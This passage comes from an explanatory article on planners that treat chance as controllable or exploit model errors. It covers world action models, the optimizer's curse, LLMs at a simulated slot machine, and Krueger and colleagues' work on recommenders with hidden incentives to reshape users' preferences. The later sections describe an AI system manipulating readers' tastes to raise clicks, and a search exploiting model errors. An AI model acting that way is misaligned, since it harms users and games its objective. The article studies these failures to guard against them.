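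Averaging over the noise doesn't correct this error, because the model's odds are wrong. The planner would value the gamble at 2.1 instead of 0.6 until somebody added the missing failures to the data. A worst-case search can make up for the rarity of failures only if the model has learned to generate them.

### Models that imagine a future and an action together

The models so far receive an action and predict what follows. A world action model generates both. In a tutorial, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define it as a policy that predicts future observations as part of choosing its actions. From the current observation $o_t$ and an instruction $l$, it draws

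$$(\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H},\; a_{t:t+H-1}) \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, l)$$

where $\hat{o}$ is the imagined observations, $a$ is the actions and $H$ is how many steps ahead the model looks. Some designs generate a video of the task first and then infer which movements would produce it. Others generate the video and the movements together, or use the video model's internal features without producing a finished video.

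Designs that generate the video first can have the same problem as Decision Transformers. A second network turns the video into movements by learning which actions usually come before the result it shows. In the safe-or-gamble example, a video of a win therefore always leads to the action "gamble", no matter how rarely the gamble wins.

Because these models draw their futures at random, a robot can generate several and choose one. *World-Coherent Decoding* (Zhang, Ito and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose without changing the existing world action model. The method favors videos to which the model assigns high probability and movements that the model generates smoothly, rather than the future with the highest reward. After the robot acts, the method compares the imagined video with what the camera recorded and uses the difference to train a small network that predicts how far each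 new candidate will be from reality.

The researchers tested this on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. When the model had seen few varied scenes in training, the method raised success in difficult scenes from 55.8% to 60.9%. On the tasks with the most steps, success rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. With a fully trained model there was little left to gain, and success rose from 91.6% to 92.3%.

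Generating more futures didn't help by itself. When the program generated several and picked one at random, success in difficult scenes was 53.5%. Ranking them only by the error that a trained network predicted gave 59.3%, so the network accounted for much of the gain. The error it learned to predict also tracked real failures. The robot failed in 4.9% of the attempts whose early videos were closest to reality and 21.2% of those whose early videos were furthest from it.

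These results don't measure how much the model relies on luck, because a video can differ from reality either by showing something impossible or by showing a possible outcome that didn't happen this time. If the model generates a video of a win and the gamble loses, the difference is large even if the model has the odds exactly right.

A perfect predictor of this difference would also favor predictable actions over valuable ones. If the gamble wins 90% of the time, a video of a win will be wrong 10% of the time, while a video of the safe action will always be right. Ranking by expected error alone therefore puts the safe action first, even though the gamble is worth 2.7. So this part of the method guards against relying on unlikely wins, but it can also reject risks worth taking, as worst-case planning does.

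Measuring reliance on luck would require a different experiment. A researcher could save the state of a simulator, have the model generate a video of the future and an action, and repeat that action many times from the saved state with new random events. If the model's videos show success far more often than the repeated attempts, its plans rely on luck or it has learned the wrong odds. RoboTwin's difficult scenes vary mainly in appearance and layout, so this test would need tasks in which chance also affects what happens after the robot starts to move.

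## What more search, better models and wider influence change

A planner can become more capable by searching longer, learning a more accurate model or gaining more influence over its surroundings. If it plans as though it could choose random outcomes, longer search makes its decisions worse. A more accurate model does not correct this error, although training on real results can. Wider influence changes the problem itself, because a stronger agent may control what is noise to a weaker one.

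### Judging a plan by its luckiest rollout

A rollout is one simulated future of a plan. Many planners draw several rollouts for each plan, and a program that scores the plan by the best of them is doing joint optimization by sampling. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3, the probability that at least one of $N$ rollouts shows a win is

$$1 - 0.8^N$$

The planner gambles whenever it sees a win. The table compares it with a planner that averages the same rollouts.

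| Rollouts | Chance of seeing a win | Real average reward, judging by the luckiest rollout | Real average reward, judging by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

With one rollout, the two rules are identical. With more rollouts, the averaging planner's results get closer to 1, the best possible, while the other planner's fall toward 0.6. As the second planner's results get worse, its average prediction rises from 1.4 with one rollout to 2.98 with twenty.

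### The optimizer's curse

Averaging still leaves a smaller error. When a scenario tree is built from too few samples, the plan that scores best is usually one that the sample happened to favor. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It affects anyone who chooses between uncertain estimates, including a company comparing investments.

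Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had made this disappointment look too small when the options' true values differ. If the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it falls to 0.07. Expected disappointment grows with the number of equally good options, reaching about 2 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

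The usual remedy is to distrust extreme estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the 2006 paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method moves each estimate toward the typical value for options of its kind, and moves noisy estimates further. Suppose a planner tries many gambles in ten rollouts each, and the best one wins five times. The raw estimate of its value is 1.5. If earlier experience equivalent to 100 tries suggests that such gambles win 20% of the time, the estimated chance of winning becomes (20 + 5)/(100 + 10), or about 23%. The gamble is then worth 0.68, so the planner keeps the safe reward. The method works only if the planner has a good idea of what is typical.

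A planner can use extra computing to consider more candidate plans or to run more rollouts of each plan. Suppose it compares 100 separate gambles, each with a 20% chance of winning, using 100 rollouts per gamble. There is a 7% chance that at least one gamble looks better than the safe reward. With 10,000 gambles, the chance rises above 99.9%. Raising the rollouts to 1,000 per gamble brings that chance down to practically zero. Considering more candidates may also turn up a better plan, so the planner has to increase candidates and rollouts together.

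### When extra search helps

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measured how both kinds of search affect planners that use video world models. In the main simulated task, a robot pushes a block toward a target. Most of the recordings show one default push, and the researchers varied how often other pushes appear. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

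When other pushes made up 5% of the recordings, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. It reduced regret even more, from 0.39 to 0.18, for a reweighted model, whose training gave extra weight to rare pushes and to those the planner tends to choose. Averaging 16 rollouts per push instead of one reduced the reweighted model's regret from 0.17 to 0.12. But when other pushes made up only 0.5% of the recordings, neither kind of search helped much. The standard model's regret stayed at about 0.75 with more than 16 candidates, and the reweighted model's was still above 0.68 with 16 rollouts.

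Kim and colleagues explain that more rollouts reduce the random variation in an estimate but not its bias. If a model wrongly shows a push moving the block to the target, averaging a thousand of its videos gives a precise but wrong estimate. Trying more candidates can then do harm by giving the planner more chances to find a push whose success the model overestimates.

Their method, CURE, checks whether the planner's decisions deserve trust before it spends more computing on them. For each fixed action $b$ that the planner could take instead, it calculates

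$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{u}_\pi - \hat{u}_b\big] - \hat{\varepsilon}\,\lVert \hat{\alpha}_b - \hat{\alpha}_\pi \rVert$$

The first term is the improvement the model predicts from following the planner's choices instead of always taking $b$. The second is a penalty equal to the model's measured error $\hat{\varepsilon}$ times a distance that is large when the planner and $b$ differ on actions that the recordings rarely contain. CURE treats a decision as reliable if no well-covered alternative scores below a small negative tolerance.

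In the block task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. Picture quality was a poor substitute for this check, since the 22% of decisions with the sharpest video had an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the others.

If the check fails because the recordings lack the necessary actions, CURE collects new recordings of those actions. At the lowest coverage, 300 new clips of the missing pushes reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of clips from the original source reduced it only to 0.38, and clips of whichever push the model rated best reduced it to 0.34.

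Pessimistic planning, which scores each action by its worst rollout, was not a good general replacement for these checks. Averaged over four tasks, it had a regret of 0.28 at the middle level of coverage and 0.15 at the highest, compared with 0.26 and 0.13 for the standard planner.

### Exploiting luck and exploiting model errors

The planners Kim and colleagues tested mostly averaged their rollouts, so they failed on rare actions because their predictions were wrong, not because they chose lucky rollouts. A search can exploit wrong predictions or lucky rollouts, and each problem needs a different fix.

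*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* gives an example that does not involve luck. It uses LeWorldModel, which predicts a single future for each plan, so the search cannot select a favorable outcome. In one block-pushing problem, an expert's actions had a predicted cost of 4.75. The search found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, but its largest movement was 2.32 times the expert's. The plan looked better because the search had moved into a region where the model's errors lowered the predicted cost.

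The paper's planner, LEAP, adds a second test, in which a separate network translates the predicted embedding into a numerical description of the scene that must also match the goal. LEAP also starts its search near actions suggested by a network trained on recordings, and keeps every action within the allowed range. Across four tasks, it succeeded in 94.8% of trials, compared with 77.5% for LeWorldModel's usual planner. The two planners differ in several ways, so the second test may account for only part of the gain.

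Like the feasibility checks on diffusion planners, this second test would accept a gamble that succeeds, so it would not stop a planner from relying on luck. Averaging over rollouts would stop this, but it would not correct the model's errors. Extra search can't recover an outcome that the model never predicts, as Chowdhury and colleagues found when they gave about 20 times as many candidates to a planner that used a single averaged future.

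### What better models can and can't fix

A joint optimizer chooses the gamble even with a perfect model, much as a Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 3 would even after training on unlimited data. A better model can also make the prediction worse. Suppose the gamble also has a one-in-a-thousand jackpot of 50. There is a 74% chance that 300 training tries don't include the jackpot, in which case the optimizer would predict at most 3. An accurate model includes the jackpot, so the optimizer predicts 50, although the jackpot adds only about 0.05 to the gamble's average value. Larger models don't always estimate the odds better either. Yang and colleagues found that the bigger video models in their benchmark were no more likely to show failures.

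Training can still fix the fault if it rewards the agent for what really happens. After 100 real gambles, the chance that gambling still looks better than playing safe is less than one in a thousand. Any method that compares real returns will therefore push the agent toward the safe action, whatever its planner predicts.

This correction is much weaker when disasters are rare. Suppose a shortcut earns 1.1 instead of 1 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 on each try, so its average value is only about 0.1. There is a 61% chance that no disaster occurs in 500 practice runs, and training will then favor the shortcut. If the disaster is irreversible, the agent may get no chance to learn from it. A simulator lets the agent try again, but it only helps if its designers included the disaster and gave it roughly the right odds.

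Training on returns can also lead the agent to the right choice for the wrong reason. A joint optimizer stops gambling once its model predicts a prize below 1, so training might lower the predicted prize from its true value of 3 to 0.9. If the chance of winning later rose to 0.9, the gamble would be worth 2.7, but the agent would still refuse it. The agent's choices would look fine at first, but an engineer could catch the error by comparing predicted prizes with real ones.

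### Language models at a slot machine

An agent built on a language model may plan in ordinary text, with no explicit search for an engineer to inspect. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) instead studied how such models gamble. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, they gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the bet with probability 0.3, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best choice was to stop immediately. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100. The researchers tried 32 combinations of instructions and ran 50 games with each.

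| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with variable bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Bet size explains part of this difference, because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go broke, while a player who bets more can go broke on one large bet. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison on three of the models with the same maximum bet in both conditions. At every maximum, the three models' average bankruptcy rate was still higher when they could choose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

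A further experiment with LLaMA suggests that the behavior that leads to bankruptcy starts after a loss. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it chose one bet of up to $70 and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. With a fixed bet, it usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change the bet, it played about 16 rounds.

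Some prompts stated both the odds and the payout, which is enough to work out that the game loses money. LLaMA still went bankrupt in 79% of those games when it could choose its bets. Among prompts with the same number of extra instructions, bankruptcy rates across four models were about 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt stated both facts. The information may have helped a little, but the models often failed to act on it.

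This resembles a planner that ignores its probabilities, but other explanations also fit. In another task, the models could stop or choose among gambles that the researchers designed to lose money. Telling them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% and made them choose the riskiest gamble more often. For a player who only wants to reach a target in a losing game, a few large bets give a better chance than many small ones. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models also raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of games, and almost never did so without the instruction.

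Lee and colleagues looked for an illusion of control by searching the models' written reasoning for keywords, including ones about having a strategy or system, using skill, beating the machine and timing a bet. In one example, Claude-3.5-Haiku noticed that two $5 bets had won and two $10 bets had lost, and suggested that smaller bets might help. The keywords appeared more often when the models set their own targets. But no human checked whether they identified the right passages, and a sensible remark such as "my strategy is to stop" could apparently match.

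Even a perfect keyword search would not show how the models choose. They learned from human writing, including many gamblers' explanations, and can produce the same phrases without any computation that selects lucky outcomes. The researchers found somewhat more direct evidence inside the two models whose weights are public. They measured how the models' internal activity differed before bold and cautious bets, then added that difference during play, which changed the size of the bets. This shows that the added activity influences betting, but not that the models believe they can control the machine.

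*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) gives another reason for caution about wording. Dubedy had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income character 7.8 and the poor character 37.4. This is largely because Dubedy instructed the rich character to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take calculated risks. The model's estimate of the risk hardly changed during play, which lasted up to 50 rounds. In one set of games, the model reported feeling "cautious" 302 times while describing its strategy as risk-seeking. Dubedy therefore argues that it added the emotion labels after making its decisions.

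Newer models sometimes gamble more than older ones. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared successive OpenAI models on choices between a certain result and a gamble. When the choices involved losses, GPT-4.1 gambled more than GPT-4o, which gambled more than GPT-4. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a gamble can be better than a certain loss. The newest models in all three studies date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the more capable models of late 2026.

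A better test would have the model predict its final balance before it plays, then compare the prediction with the average result over many runs of its plan.

### Noise that the agent can influence

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and treat something it can affect as noise, like the cars that ignored their influence on other drivers. As an agent becomes more capable, it may be able to affect more of the things it once could not.

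Suppose a computer's random number generator decides whether the gamble wins, and the agent works out how to predict it. If the agent knows the next result before choosing, it gambles only when it will win and averages 1.4. If it can also wait without penalty until a win is due, it gets 3 every time. A hindsight planner and a joint optimizer wrongly predicted these values for an ordinary agent, but the values are correct for an agent with these abilities.

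The agent can benefit from this without joint optimization. Once its model includes the generator and the option of waiting, an expected-value planner also values waiting for a win at 3. The planner can treat the outcome as controllable because the model specifies which action brings it about. A joint optimizer would predict 3 even if the agent had learned nothing about the generator.

Influence can be harder to notice when it works through people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a program that recommends articles and is rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can earn more reward by predicting better, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Standard training methods assume that a program's output doesn't affect the data it will receive later, but these recommendations can change people's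 interests or drive some of them away.

Krueger and colleagues, using a definition from Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, say that a program has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior would improve its score. It has an incentive to influence a variable, called a control incentive, only if its action affects the variable and the variable affects the score. For example, the recommender's choice of articles affects users' interests, which affect clicks. The incentive is hidden if the training method wouldn't teach the program to pursue it, however long training lasted.

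In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average 0. The best honest prediction is 0 for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error and removes the first number's whole variance, so it lowers total error when that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training, which adjusts each prediction using only its immediate error, passed the test because its predictions stayed near 0.

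The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The replacement step compares learners after their earlier predictions have affected later numbers, so it can favor those that make the future easier to predict. Failure rates were high, although the score itself was the same as before. In the researchers' simulation of news recommendations, population-based training also made users' interests change earlier, faster and further.

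### Treating a variable as out of reach on purpose

Designers may want a planner to treat a variable as outside its control even when the planner can influence it. Suppose a recommender can show either a balanced article or an inflammatory one for two days. The balanced article gets 10 clicks a day. The inflammatory one gets 9 on the first day, but it changes readers' tastes so that it gets 15 on the second. A planner that models this change predicts 24 clicks from the inflammatory article and 20 from the balanced one, so it has an incentive to manipulate readers. If the planner treats their tastes as fixed, it predicts only 18 clicks from the inflammatory article and chooses the balanced one.

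This approach is attractive because designers don't need to list every form of manipulation in advance. Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A program with an incentive to preserve preferences might try to keep users from good arguments that would change their minds.

But a planner that ignores its influence on the audience can't foresee the damage it does either. Suppose the inflammatory article instead gets 11 clicks on the first day and offends so many readers that it gets only 2 on the second. A planner that treats its audience as fixed predicts 22 clicks and publishes the article, while an accurate planner predicts 13 and avoids it. Hiding the incentive to change people's preferences also doesn't prohibit changing them, so the program may still do so by accident.

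The separation is also fragile. A company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month is selecting for long-term influence, even if each one plans only one step ahead. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

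A designer could keep both models. The planner would choose among articles as if tastes were fixed, and a separate check would use the accurate model to predict what would happen. In the first example, the planner would choose the balanced article because it would not count clicks gained by changing readers' tastes. In the second, the check would predict 13 clicks, not the planner's 22, and reject the inflammatory article. The company would still need an accurate model of how the program affects people, and would have to avoid using that model or monthly click totals to select a program that is better at influencing them.
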